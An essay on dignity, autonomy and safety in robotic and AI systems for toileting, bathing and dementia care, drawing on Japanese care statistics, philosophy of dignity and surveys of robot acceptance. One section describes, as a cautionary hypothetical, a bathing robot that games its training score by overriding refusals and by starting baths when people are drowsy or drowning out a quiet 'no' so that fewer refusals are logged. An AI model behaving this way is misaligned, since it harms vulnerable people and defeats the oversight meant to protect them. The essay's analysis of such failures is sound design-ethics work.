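# Dignity, autonomy and safety in AI systems for toileting, bathing and dementia care

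## Intimate care and the machines used in it

Intimate care is help with tasks that expose or touch the private parts of a person's body, mainly toileting, continence care, washing and undressing. Care workers, who include paid nurses and assistants, provide it in care homes, hospitals and private homes, and family carers provide a great deal of it unpaid. Most care recipients are old, and many have dementia, but they also include people recovering from a stroke or an operation and people with lifelong disabilities.

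Machines have begun to do parts of intimate care. Some only monitor a bed and alert staff when its occupant gets up, while others wash, lift or talk to the person. Broadly defined, a care robot is any machine that senses and acts on or near the care recipient's body, including humanoid robots and toilets that wash and dry the user. Choosing each machine's goals is hard because the person's safety, wishes and dignity can conflict within the same few minutes.

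### A toilet visit and a bed bath

Suppose an 86-year-old woman in a care home has dementia and can stand for about a minute if she has something to hold. She starts plucking at her trousers. A care worker who knows her takes this to mean she needs the toilet and asks, in a short sentence, whether she would like to go. This may be the only question anyone asks her during the visit. The worker brings a wheelchair, puts an arm behind her back and helps her up. For a moment their bodies press together and the woman's weight is on legs that might give way. In the toilet she stands again, gripping the rail with both hands while the worker pulls down her trousers and underwear, and she cannot cover herself without letting go.

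Once she is sitting, the worker must either stay, in case she tries to get up alone, or wait behind the door so she can empty her bowels unwatched. If another bell rings, the worker may hurry her. Afterwards the worker wipes her from front to back, checks for sore or broken skin, fits a clean pad, pulls up her clothes and takes her to the basin to wash her hands.

A bed bath takes longer and gives the woman being washed fewer ways to get away. The worker brings warm water, cloths and towels, shuts the door, explains the bath and asks whether now is a good time. The worker then undresses her beneath a towel and uncovers, washes, dries and re-covers one part of her body at a time, usually starting with the face, then the arms, chest, belly and legs. To wash her back, the worker rolls her onto her side, facing the wall, so she cannot see who is touching her. The genitals and the skin around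 the anus come last, with fresh water. Done patiently, this keeps most of her body covered most of the time, but if the worker rushes and pulls off her nightdress at the start, she lies naked and cold until the end.

Washing even the less private parts of the body involves a lot of handling. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians wearing pressure-sensing gloves as they washed six able-bodied volunteers, aged 22 to 31, with wet wipes. In the recordings that simulated full assistance, the clinicians raised and lowered the volunteers' limbs. During one stroke up the back, contact at the left shoulder held the volunteer steady. The clinicians used only mild pressure on the face. The volunteers sat on a stool, so the recordings don't fully represent a bed bath.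 Research-ethics restrictions also excluded the chest and pelvis, so a robot that learns from this dataset will have no human example of washing these intimate areas.

### Who needs the help, and who gives it

Japan publishes unusually detailed figures on both care and care machines, so much of the evidence comes from there. In fiscal 2025, 6.85 million people used its public long-term care insurance at least once, including 761,200 in special nursing homes, according to *介護費用が12兆円超 前年比2800億円増、過去最高〈厚労省〉* (2026), a report on government statistics in the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞. Far from all of them need intimate care, since 1.36 million used preventive services, which are for people with lighter needs. Dementia will add to the demand. 薬師寺's *介護崩壊を回避せよ。要介護者の増加を防ぎ、介護度アップを抑え、認知症状を改善するには。* (2026) quotes a projection by Kyushu University and other researchers that 5.84 million older people in Japan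 will have dementia in 2040 if the 2022 rates for each age and sex still hold.

Japan's care workforce is not keeping up with demand. Prefectures estimate that the country needs about 2.40 million care workers in fiscal 2026 and will need 2.72 million in 2040, according to *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides from the health ministry (厚生労働省). Japan had 2.15 million in 2022. The number fell to 2.126 million in 2023, the first fall since the insurance scheme began in 2000, and barely changed in 2024, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网.

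溝川 (2026) found in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* that 64.0% of nursing homes were short of staff in late 2025. That share was five points lower than a year earlier, but the average shortfall had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5. The shortage may be worse in home care. The Japan Times (2025) reported a union survey in which 89.4% of home-care managers had turned down at least one request in about a year because they lacked staff.

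Pay is part of the explanation. Full-time care workers earned an average of 348,690 yen a month in July 2026, including bonuses, up 16,690 yen from a year earlier, according to 福祉新聞's *介護職の平均給与34万9000円 前年同月より1万6000円増* (2026). The figure covers only employers that receive a public wage supplement. Members of a government subcommittee had objected that care wages were still well below the average for all industries, according to 厚生労働省's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等の課題* (2025). The work is also heavy, and 凤凰网 reports that each Japanese care worker does about 40 lifts a day. The Associated Press gives similar reasons for the shortage of home care aides in the United States, citing low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

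### The machines in use and in the laboratory

The best count of care machines comes from *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a survey that Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) ran between September and November 2025. The table's first column of figures covers 2,565 residential and overnight services, and the other two cover every surveyed service that had bought the device.

| Type of device | Residential services that have it | Buyers that no longer use it | Mean price per device (yen) |
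|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (mostly bed and room sensors) | 47.2% | 1.8% | 250,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3.3 million |
| Transfer (lifting) aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% | 390,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | 420,000 |

**Sensing.** A typical bed sensor lies under the mattress, registers movement and alerts staff when the person sits up or leaves the bed. The share of residential services with monitoring devices was 30.0% in fiscal 2022 and grew by more than half over the next three years, but only a third of the services that own them have enough to cover everyone in their care. Continence sensors are much rarer. They belong to the ministry's toileting category, which also includes movable toilets that dispose of waste and devices that help with clothing in the toilet. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, reports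 that the bed maker Paramount Bed showed a sensor that detects a bowel movement in a diaper and a device that logs toilet visits at a Tokyo equipment fair in October 2026. Both feed into the firm's sleep-monitoring system.

Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), an article on a French news site, gives a higher figure for bed sensors. It reports that 66.7% of Japanese residential facilities use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid. The article attributes both numbers to the Care Work Foundation's (介護労働安定センター) survey of 8,955 establishments on 1 October 2025. The foundation has surveyed employers every year since fiscal 2002, according to its release for an earlier edition, *令和５年度「介護労働実態調査」結果の概要について* (2024).

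The article's 9.1% for transfer aids is close to what the ministry's data suggest, but its 66.7% for monitoring devices is much higher. In the ministry's data, 15.8% of residential services have a transfer aid. About four-fifths of these presumably still use it, and about four-fifths of services that use transfer or mobility aids do so nearly every day, which gives roughly 10%. The same rough calculation for monitoring devices gives about 42%. Differences in the mix of homes probably account for much of the gap. The ministry's residential group includes short-stay services and small group homes for people with dementia, which have less equipment. About 60% of the group homes had care technology of any kind, compared with about 90% of special nursing homes. It is safer to say that about half of Japan's residential services have monitoring devices, though 66.7% may well be right for a narrower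 set of facilities.

**Washing.** Toilet seats that spray warm water and then blow warm air are common in Japanese homes, and a person who can sit on one may not need help wiping. Bathing aids are the most expensive devices in the table. Many are tubs with a powered seat or stretcher that carries the person into the water, but a care worker still does the washing. Robots that wash skin are still mostly in the laboratory. They include fixed shower robots and bed-bath arms that can come to the person; Lakshmipathy and colleagues tested theirs on a mannequin. Progress may be faster in China, where 凤凰网 describes a Shenzhen company's humanoid care robots, meant to help with toileting, bathing and dressing, and mentions trials of similar products in care homes.

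**Lifting.** Transfer aids are either powered supports that the care worker wears or separate machines that take some or all of the care recipient's weight. According to Actu Alt Plus, Japan subsidises transfer and bathing robots at up to 1 million yen each, compared with 300,000 yen for other devices. Nearly a fifth of the services that bought a transfer aid have nonetheless stopped using it. Robots that pick a person up unaided have long been shown in demonstrations. The RIBA-II prototype lifted a patient in 2011, and the AIREC humanoid has now moved a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair in a laboratory.

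Conversation robots are well known but scarce. Actu Alt Plus puts their daily use at 1.0% across all types of Japanese care service. A more practical kind of robot reminds people to do things. In a University of New Hampshire pilot, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 several times a day prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia, to eat lunch, drink water or exercise at home. It asks him first, and he answers yes or no. ABC News also reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and could hurt a frail person by falling. For now, some developers limit their robots to tasks that don't involve touching people. 서 watched a remote-controlled robot from Enactic fold laundry, and a representative said the aim was to take over tasks that do not need a care worker.

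Care providers buy most of this equipment to reduce the strain on their staff. Among owners of transfer aids in the ministry's survey, 94.1% gave staff strain as a reason for buying and 46.0% gave better care. For bathing aids, the figures were 93.2% and 59.5%. Owners of toileting aids cited better care slightly more often than staff strain, at 71.2% to 67.9%. Reducing strain on staff is a legitimate reason to buy a machine, but a home that buys one for that purpose may end up judging its success only by that measure.

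### Objectives, constraints and the finished bath

In AI, an objective is the quantity or ranked list of goals that people build or train a system to achieve. A bed sensor's objective is simply to alert staff when the person leaves the bed and otherwise stay silent. A robot that learns usually needs a score. Engineers let it try many ways of moving, often in simulation, score each attempt, and adjust the robot towards whatever scored well. The score usually covers only part of what the engineers care about. Lakshmipathy and colleagues point out that the performance measure for some earlier bathing robots was the percentage of debris removed from the skin. A robot could score very well on that measure even if the person being bathed shivered or shouted.

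Suppose that a care home's robot is trained with a score that counts only finished baths. If a woman in bed says no and pulls her arm away, the robot earns a point only by carrying on, so training pushes it to do so. This can happen without malice or any understanding of what she said. The designers never wanted her washed by force, but they left her refusal out of the score. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that its designers did not want.

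The obvious repair is to deduct *k* points each time the robot's log shows that it overrode a refusal. If the log records a refusal with probability *p*, carrying on earns 1 − *pk* points on average, and stopping earns 0. With a penalty of 2 and a perfect log, carrying on earns −1, so training favours stopping. If the log records only 40% of refusals, carrying on earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so training favours carrying on. The robot could also raise its score by making *p* smaller. If it started baths when people were drowsy, or ran the water loudly enough to cover a quiet "no", it would gain points without treating anyone better.

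A constraint is a limit that a system may not cross, whatever it would gain by doing so. If "stop when the person refuses" is a constraint, no number of finished baths can outweigh a refusal, and nobody has to guess how large the penalty for ignoring one should be. The constraint does nothing about refusals that the robot fails to detect. Someone also has to specify whether a turned head, a groan or a hand closing on the cloth counts as a refusal. This work is called value specification, which means stating what a system should aim at and what it must not do, precisely enough for the system to act on it. The specification also has to cover what the robot does after it stops, since a robot that halts at every flinch and does nothing more will leave the person half washed on a wet sheet.

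## What dignity means in toileting and bathing

A rule that makes a robot stop when a person refuses care does not protect someone who never objects. She may sit through a shower without protest while the door is open and two care workers discuss her weight as if she were not there. Most people would say this violates her dignity. Anyone who wants a machine or a care home to avoid this needs to know what dignity means, and philosophers and nurses disagree about that.

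### Four kinds of dignity

Nursing researchers often start from a classification that the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt developed for a European project on dignity and older people. *Dignity in long-term care* (Kane and de Vries, 2016) describes its four kinds of dignity. Human worth, which Nordenfelt calls *Menschenwürde*, belongs equally to all people for as long as they live. Dignity of merit comes with formal or informal status. Dignity of moral stature depends on a person's own conduct. Dignity of identity is a person's sense of being someone in particular, with an intact body and mind, a past, and ties to other people. Illness and the way others behave can damage it.

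Suppose a retired judge in a care home wakes in a soiled bed, and a care worker changes him with the door open to the corridor. Even if the care worker acts as though he had no human worth, the fault is in the care and his worth is unchanged. He also keeps his formal merit, because the incident doesn't undo his career as a judge, though visitors who glimpse him through the door may find it harder to see him as a judge afterwards.

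Losing control of his bowels should not affect his moral stature either, because it is not a misdeed, though people sometimes react as if it were. *The canary in the coal mine*, a study of continence care on hospital wards, describes a woman with dementia who had spread faeces on the wall. As the staff cleaned her hands, they kept telling her that she was sick, which attributed the act to her illness rather than her character. They also told her "we are not servants", so their own standing was evidently threatened too.

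The damage is mostly to dignity of identity. The judge has washed and dressed himself in private for eighty years, and now a stranger wipes him while others walk past. Nordenfelt thought this kind of dignity was the most important in illness and old age. Kane and de Vries reviewed 29 articles on long-term care and concluded that identity and human worth mattered most to care recipients, relatives and staff, though only nine of the articles were empirical.

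Other philosophers classify dignity differently. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, discusses Doris Schroeder's "comportment dignity", the outward bearing that society expects of an adult, and points out that a robot could damage it by carrying someone as if they were a baby. Social dignity is a useful name for everything the soiled bed and the open door put at risk, which is a person's standing in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. It covers most of dignity of identity and the part of dignity of merit that depends on how others see someone. Some people argue that a machine threatens social dignity less than a human helper does.

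### Whether respect for autonomy is enough

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that medical ethics could drop the word "dignity". According to a chapter in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she held that the word is at worst a slogan used in place of an argument and at best a restatement of something clearer. In her view, for example, people who appeal to dignity at the end of life are really asking doctors to respect the patient's own decisions about treatment. Sharkey's observation that campaigners for and against assisted dying both claim to be defending dignity gives this view some support. On Macklin's account, a care worker should shut the bathroom door because the person wants it shut, and the word "dignity" adds nothing.

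A harder case is a man with advanced dementia who lies on his bed with his gown around his waist, exposed to visitors passing his open door. He does not notice and shows no sign of minding. His exposure does not go against his present choices, because he has made none. A robot that logged only refusals and signs of distress would record no problem.

Macklin could reply that the man closed the door throughout his adult life, so leaving him exposed goes against what he would have wanted (how far earlier wishes should bind is a question about consent). That reply works for him but not for a woman in the next room who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth and never formed a view about being seen naked, and few people would think it matters less to close her door.

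Macklin's own formula covers more than autonomy, though. Ostaszkiewicz, Dickson-Swift and colleagues (2020), in *A concept analysis of dignity-protective continence care for care dependent older people*, quote her as including respect for persons, confidentiality and the avoidance of "discrimination and abusive practices". She could therefore call the open door abusive, but since the woman has chosen nothing and feels nothing, whatever makes it abusive must be a worth that she has regardless of her choices and feelings. That is what Nordenfelt means by human worth. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues similarly that we could replace "dignity" with "intrinsic value" and lose little, but that if we replaced it with "autonomy", we would have to accept that voluntary slavery does not infringe anyone's dignity. So the word is dispensable,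 as Macklin says, but autonomy alone cannot replace it. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the replies to Macklin, found that some of them attacked claims she had never made.

Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, offers an account of dignity that covers people who cannot notice whether they are treated with it. Ryan starts from three British court cases about infants with devastating brain damage, who could not see, hear or respond and probably felt nothing. The judges said that further treatment would offend the infants' dignity, but theories that base dignity on reason or sentience cannot explain how. Ryan borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that respect can mean giving a fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. On this view, treating a patient with dignity means weighing the morally important facts about them, such as their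 vulnerability to harm, and acting accordingly.

Ryan's account handles the open door fairly well. The staff have failed the man if the door is open because nobody thought about him, but not if it is open because he panics in closed rooms and someone has pulled a screen across and tucked a blanket round him. The account leaves it to others to say which facts count, and Ryan regards that flexibility as a strength, but in a care home it is also a risk. Ryan takes the important facts from what bioethics and the law already accept, whereas a home with rushed staff has its own accepted practice, which may include leaving doors open.

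### What care recipients and staff report

People who receive intimate care talk more about doors, waiting and gloves than about worth. Holmberg and Godskesen (2022) did 170 hours of fieldwork over six months at a public nursing home in rural Sweden for *Dignity in bodily care at the end of life*. They collected 39 observations and 35 interviews averaging 70 minutes. The 19 residents who took part had a mean age of about 90, and 12 needed help to use the toilet.

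These residents described failing to use the toilet as the most humiliating thing that could happen to them, and long waits for help sometimes caused this. Toilet doors stood wide open while people sat naked on the toilet or in the shower. Residents wanted to know what was coming before anyone touched them. Staff explained what they were doing as they did it, but the fieldwork recorded no case of them asking permission first. They sometimes talked over residents' heads, or left in the middle of care without saying when they would be back.

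Small practical arrangements also upset residents. They disliked having to shower sitting on the toilet seat, where they emptied their bowels. Some felt humiliated when care workers put on gloves to wash their faces. One 87-year-old compared the weekly shower routine to the handling of cattle. Staff also gave good care, such as listening to residents who were frightened or spoke of dying, hugging people, and letting them sleep longer when they asked. Holmberg and Godskesen judged the failing body to be the greatest threat to dignity. One resident found it degrading that she could no longer manage her bra, even though the care worker who helped her had done nothing wrong. Better manners cannot remove that kind of loss, though a device that gave her back some control might reduce it.

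For *More than just a task* (2021), Thompson, McClement and colleagues spent about 600 hours observing daily life in two Canadian city nursing homes, each with roughly 175 to 200 residents. They also formally observed eleven residents receiving care, for nine hours in total, and held 18 interviews with residents, 12 with relatives and 23 with staff and managers. Residents felt dismissed when busy staff told them to wait or to "go in your brief" (use the incontinence pad), and they felt hurried on the toilet. Good care workers took residents' shame seriously. When people cried after wetting themselves for the first time, one worker would tell them that these things happen and that the staff would fix it. Another had learned that people with cognitive impairment tense up when they are in pain and cannot say so. The same worker admitted that a heavy workload made some staff loud and overbearing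 when waking residents in the morning.

The two studies agree closely, and they fit the wider literature on continence. Ostaszkiewicz and colleagues screened 625 articles, kept 18, and found 50 attributes of dignified continence care. They sorted these into six groups, with autonomy alongside respect, empathy, trust, privacy and communication. They also identified 15 attributes of the physical and social surroundings.

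However, most of this evidence comes from people who can talk. Holmberg and Godskesen accepted only residents who could describe their experiences, and excluded two whose minds declined quickly during the study. In the Canadian study, the researcher usually listened from outside the door during toileting and bathing. *Continence care quality from the perspective of older adults in long-term care*, a scoping review, confirms that few studies have asked older people about the quality of their continence care. The research therefore includes almost no one like the man humming on his bed.

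In *Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions*, Parviainen and Pirhonen (2017) present an argument but no new data. They point out that people with dementia still communicate through gesture and touch, so a nurse giving a shower may notice a slight tremble and change what she is doing. A care worker who treats the body as an object to push, lift or drain will miss it. Parviainen and Pirhonen thought that a robot might measure skin temperature and pulse but could not understand the situation as the person being washed did. That was a judgement about the robots of 2017, and better sensing could overturn part of it.

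### Capabilities

Sharkey found the lists of dignities too untidy for judging care robots and turned to the capability approach instead. In the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version, a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of each of ten capabilities. These include bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play, control over one's environment, and affiliation, which covers both the company of others and "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation".

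A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose to. Nussbaum borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat. The same distinction applies to continence pads. A woman who chooses to wear a pad on a long car journey may end up as wet as a woman who uses hers because nobody answers the bell, but the second woman did not have the option of using a toilet.

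The capabilities approach also guards against taking contentment at face value. People with few options often lower their wishes to match, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. One 91-year-old in the Swedish home had decided that four assisted trips to the toilet a day were enough because the staff were so busy. A satisfaction survey might count this resident as content, but under the capabilities approach the home still owes them more than it provides.

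By Nussbaum's list of capabilities, a robot that helps someone move about adds to their bodily integrity and, through it, to their social contact and self-respect. The same robot can humiliate people if it lifts them as though they were objects. Nussbaum does not base capabilities on rationality, so people with advanced dementia have the same claim to them as anyone else. Care workers have that claim too, so the strain on their backs also matters.

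Sharkey also reports problems with Nussbaum's list of capabilities. It omits privacy, which readers have to infer from non-humiliation. It barely covers how humiliation feels or how a person looks to others, and it gives the right to seek work the same weight as bodily integrity, even for a ninety-year-old. Nussbaum originally refused to trade one capability against another, but she later accepted that in tragic choices some may take priority if they make others possible or remove a disadvantage that damages the rest of a person's life. Reliable help to reach the toilet plausibly qualifies, since a person who fears an accident in public may give up outings and visitors.

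### Care ethics and design requirements

Care ethics starts from the relationship between the person who needs care and those who give it. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) explains the political theorist Joan Tronto's influential version, which divides care into four phases, each with its own virtue. Attentiveness means noticing a need, as a care worker does when she sees a woman plucking at her trousers. Responsibility means that someone takes the need on, which may not happen when a bed alarm rings on four phones at once. Competence means doing the work properly, because a well-meaning care worker can still scald someone. Responsiveness means finding out how the person has received the care and whether a new need has appeared, so bathing someone involves more than getting their skin clean.

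Aimee van Wynsberghe, a robot ethicist, turned this into a design method called care-centred value-sensitive design. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, designers first specify the context, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot. They then work out how each moral element appears in that practice and whether the robot would strengthen or weaken it. Van Wynsberghe replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that the care recipient and care worker respond to each other.

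For a robot arm that washes people in a care home, the method might yield requirements like these. For attentiveness, the care worker would stand where she can see the person's face instead of watching a screen. For responsibility, the home would name one person who answers for each bath and can stop the arm. For competence, there would be limits on force and water temperature. For reciprocity, the arm would wait for a response before moving to the next part of the body, and the person could take the cloth and wash herself.

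Yuan and colleagues found that the method has rarely been used to design social robots for aged care, perhaps because designers cannot easily predict how a robot will change a care routine, and older people and care workers may struggle to imagine a machine they have never seen. Their review applied Tronto's elements to 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care. The robots could not match the attentiveness of human caregivers, and they sometimes added to the caregivers' burdens. These were social robots used for company, daily assistance and therapeutic training, so the findings apply only indirectly to washing.

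The capability approach and care ethics would probably lead to different judgements of a shower cabin that washes a person well, at any hour she likes, with nobody else in the room. She gains control, cleanliness and privacy, and loses a little company, so a capability assessment might well favour it. Sharkey notes that Nussbaum's list does not distinguish care by a person from care by a machine. In care ethics, something is missing because nobody is there to notice if she begins to dread the cabin. The capability approach seems more useful for deciding what options a home should offer, and care ethics for deciding what should happen during the wash.

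### Violation and neglect

Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, connect these ideas to the notion of a worth that nobody can lose. That worth places demands on other people, however badly a person is treated or behaves. How fully others meet those demands varies from day to day, and when people say that someone has "lost their dignity", they mean that the demands have not been met.

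Laitinen and colleagues identify three demands: to protect people as vulnerable beings with needs, to respect them as agents, and to engage with them as subjects who think and feel. Others can violate each demand by acting or neglect it by failing to act. In a bath, scalding someone violates the first demand, and leaving sore skin unwashed neglects it. Gripping a woman's wrist so that she cannot reach the tap violates her agency, and never offering her the cloth neglects it. Care workers violate the third demand when they mock what she says about the water, and neglect it when they don't ask her how it feels.

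By this distinction, a robot that stops at every flinch neglects a person's dignity without violating it. Respecting people's agency does not mean making them do everything themselves. Laitinen and colleagues mention a care-home resident who could not move around unaided but kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where to put things. Someone who cannot lift her arms can direct her own bath in the same way.

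A robot that is not a moral agent has no duties, so it cannot be guilty of anything. Laitinen and colleagues say that it falls under "ought-to-be" norms, which state how a thing ought to be. A chair, for example, ought to be strong enough to hold a person's weight. The corresponding duties fall on legislators and on the people who make, sell, buy and use the robot. Laitinen and colleagues doubt that a robot could meet the third demand by itself, since it cannot care about anyone. A person with plenty of human company at other times might not much miss being cared about during a wash.

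### Signs an observer can check

Ostaszkiewicz and colleagues observed in 2020 that nobody had a way to measure whether continence care protects dignity. The table offers an untested checklist for a bath, based on the complaints and good practice that the nursing studies describe. A person or a machine could pass the first four rows while the care recipient hated the bath, so the last row should count most. Having a stranger or a camera in the bathroom to observe would also reduce the care recipient's privacy. Listening from outside the door, as the Canadian researchers did, would cover much of the list, though not the first row.

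| What to check | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | The door is shut, and only the part that the helper is washing is bare | The person is naked for longer than the washing requires, or passers-by can see in |
| Warning before touch | A few words, or the sight of the cloth, come before each new part of the body | The first warning is the touch itself |
| Pace | The helper waits for an answer and lets the person do what she can | The next step begins while she is still reacting to the last, or the helper leaves without explanation |
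| Form of address | The helper uses the name she prefers and speaks to her | Staff use baby talk, or discuss her as if she were absent |
| Response to distress | Tensing, trembling, crying or pulling away leads to a pause and a change of approach | Washing carries on unchanged, or stops and leaves her cold and wet |

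## Being washed by a machine or by a person

A care worker who shuts the bathroom door to protect someone's privacy usually has to stay in the room with them. Some ethicists think a machine could protect privacy better, because nobody else would need to be there. They rely on claims about habits, shame and machines, each of which is open to doubt.

### The social-dignity argument

Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick*, give the fullest version. Following the researcher Nora Jacobson, they divide social dignity into the respect a person has for herself and the respect that other people's behaviour conveys to her. They think that washing, dressing and emptying the bowels mainly affect self-respect, because adults have learned to do these things out of sight. Their reasoning is roughly this:

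1. Adults normally wash, dress and use the toilet alone, and doing so helps them keep their self-respect.
2. A human helper is a witness, so her presence costs the care recipient some self-respect, however kind she is.
3. A robot is a tool, and a tool is not a witness.
4. So care recipients will usually prefer a robot for these tasks, and offering them one is often better for their dignity.

Felber and colleagues apply their argument only to what people like to do in private, and would leave hairdressing, meals and medical examinations to humans. They expect care workers to benefit too, through more time for conversation, less embarrassment and less sexual harassment by the people they wash.

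The first premise generalises about habits, which vary. Many people in Japan bathe naked among strangers of the same sex, and a man with a lifelong disability may never have washed alone. Felber and colleagues allow for this by limiting the claim to people who are not used to being helped, but that excludes a lot of care recipients. A woman who needs help with four toilet visits a day has been helped nearly 1,500 times after a year, and she may or may not still mind. Being alone in a bathroom also normally means deciding how hot the water is and when to get out. A machine can let her wash alone without giving her control over those decisions.

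On the second premise, how distressing it is to be seen depends on who sees you and how many people do. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, analysed interviews with 67 older people, family carers and care workers in Switzerland. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a series of different care workers, because it made her uncomfortable that so many people saw her in that state. If the number of people is the problem, the home could also help by sending the same two workers each time. A family carer said that shame persists far into dementia, especially in men washed by women, and that a male apprentice was out of the question for her mother-in-law. A home whose staff are mostly women cannot always arrange for male residents to be washed by men.

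A witness can also help. The Canadian care worker who comforted residents after they wet themselves could do so only because she had seen what had happened. And some of the shame comes from losing an ability rather than from being seen. The Swedish resident who could no longer manage her bra would still have been unable to do it herself if a robot had helped her.

Some evidence supports the third premise, though little of it involves nakedness. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, found that service robots can reduce customers' embarrassment. In *Do you wanna dance?*, a study of robots that advise pharmacy customers, people valued being able to buy emergency contraception without feeling ashamed or judged. Mihailov and Wangmo cite an experiment in which people told a faceless avatar more about a personal event than they told a human-looking one.

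A robot's face and manner might matter too. *Embarrassment in HRI* compared robots that responded to an embarrassing incident with empathy, neutrality or ridicule. Average shame ratings ranged from 2.28 for ridicule to 2.53 for empathy, a difference that could easily be chance. Felber and colleagues cite work suggesting that people feel more observed the more human a machine looks, and recommend that robots for intimate care not look human. The third premise therefore fits a humanoid robot less well than a toilet that washes and dries the user.

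### Which helper people say they would prefer

If the argument is right, people who imagine being helped to wash should feel more comfortable with a robot than with a human. Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*. In June 2020, they asked 1,273 American adults to imagine that they unexpectedly needed nursing care and had to move into a care home, either tomorrow or in 25 years. About half read that a human was responsible for their ward, and the rest that a robot was. Everyone then read one scene in which the helper assisted them with personal hygiene and another in which the helper brought them a glass of water and encouraged them to drink. They rated how comfortable they would feel in each scene, from 0 to 6.

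The human scored higher than the robot both for personal hygiene (3.93 against 3.37) and for the glass of water (4.84 against 4.06). Each participant rated only one kind of helper, so these are comparisons between groups, but they count against the claim that people will usually prefer a robot for intimate care.

The pattern gives the argument a little support. Schönmann and colleagues had expected the gap between human and robot to be wider in the washing scene than in the water scene, but it was narrower, at 0.56 points compared with 0.78. The human's score fell by 0.91 points from the water scene to the washing scene, while the robot's fell by only 0.69. The absence of a witness might explain this difference of about a fifth of a point. Schönmann and colleagues suggest another possible reason. Both scenes included conversation, which people tend not to want from robots, and participants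 may have noticed it more when the task was only fetching a drink.

The 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, however, showed no significant difference in comfort between the human and the robot in either scene. From the published regression, their average scores for personal hygiene work out at about 4.8 with a human and 4.9 with a robot, compared with 3.8 and 3.2 among everyone else. They were therefore more comfortable than other participants with both helpers, and the gap was larger for the robot. Schönmann and colleagues suggest that people who already receive care compare the robot with the care they actually get, while everyone else compares it with an ideal.

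This result is easy to overstate. It comes from only 114 participants, 57 who rated the human and 57 who rated the robot. A rough calculation from the same regression puts the true gap anywhere from about half a point in the human's favour to about half a point in the robot's, so these participants may have preferred humans almost as strongly as the whole sample did. Of the 114, 84 were men, though women made up three-fifths of the whole sample. When the researchers also allowed the robot's effect to vary with age and gender, the extra effect of needing care was no longer statistically significant for personal hygiene.

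The design has other limits. Participants classified themselves as needing care or not. They came from an online panel and averaged 47 years old, about twenty years younger than the average American care recipient. Among those who did not need care, older people were less comfortable with a robot washing them. The scenes did not describe the robot, so each person rated whatever machine they imagined. An online survey is also unlikely to reach anyone with advanced dementia.

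For *A robotic shower system*, Klein and Schlömer (2017) showed drawings and a non-working model of a shower called I-SUPPORT to 14 older adults and 9 care workers in Germany. The planned shower had a motorised chair and a soft robotic arm, which the person would direct by voice, gesture or remote control. The older adults were generally positive, as long as it let them look after themselves, and they liked the privacy, but some still wanted a person to help them.

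Klein and Schlömer also asked participants to mark the values that mattered most to them. The 11 older adults who did so gave nine marks to autonomy, seven to the machine's effect on their self-image, and four to privacy. Choosing when to shower, and for how long, may have mattered more to them than not being seen. With groups this small, the marks are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

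The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a more recent survey from South Korea, in which Kyung Hee University questioned 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community in September 2026. Of these, 41.3% thought the robot would be hard to use, 31.7% worried about it touching their body, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit. Most presumably still washed themselves, so they too were imagining a future in which they needed help. The two-thirds who did not name touch as a worry may still not want a robot to touch them.

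Some people would divide the work in the opposite way to Felber and colleagues. One older person in the Swiss interviews was happy for a robot to bring food and tablets but did not want it to handle "the personal things". *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The caregivers were more in favour of using robots for logistics and heavy physical work than for tasks with a lot of personal interaction. Bathing someone is both heavy and personal, and none of the four kinds of robot in the survey bathed people.

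These studies support offering a machine to people who want one, but not assuming that most people will want one. They provide almost no evidence about people who cannot answer a questionnaire.

### Losing company and being handled

In 2006 the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow wrote that they strongly suspected robots would end up replacing care staff, whatever their designers intended. Felber and colleagues take this seriously, and admit that if intimate care is the only human help someone receives, handing it to a robot will isolate them further. This may be common, since care workers in Klein and Schlömer's study said they are often the only person a care recipient meets all day.

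The same care workers said that during a shower they also talk with the person and coax her into doing what she still can, such as taking the cloth and washing her own face. They also check her skin and may catch a pressure sore early. One of them had heard from friends in home care that clients would rather talk for five minutes than have their backs washed. A machine that only washes people therefore replaces part of the care worker's job, and somebody still has to do the rest.

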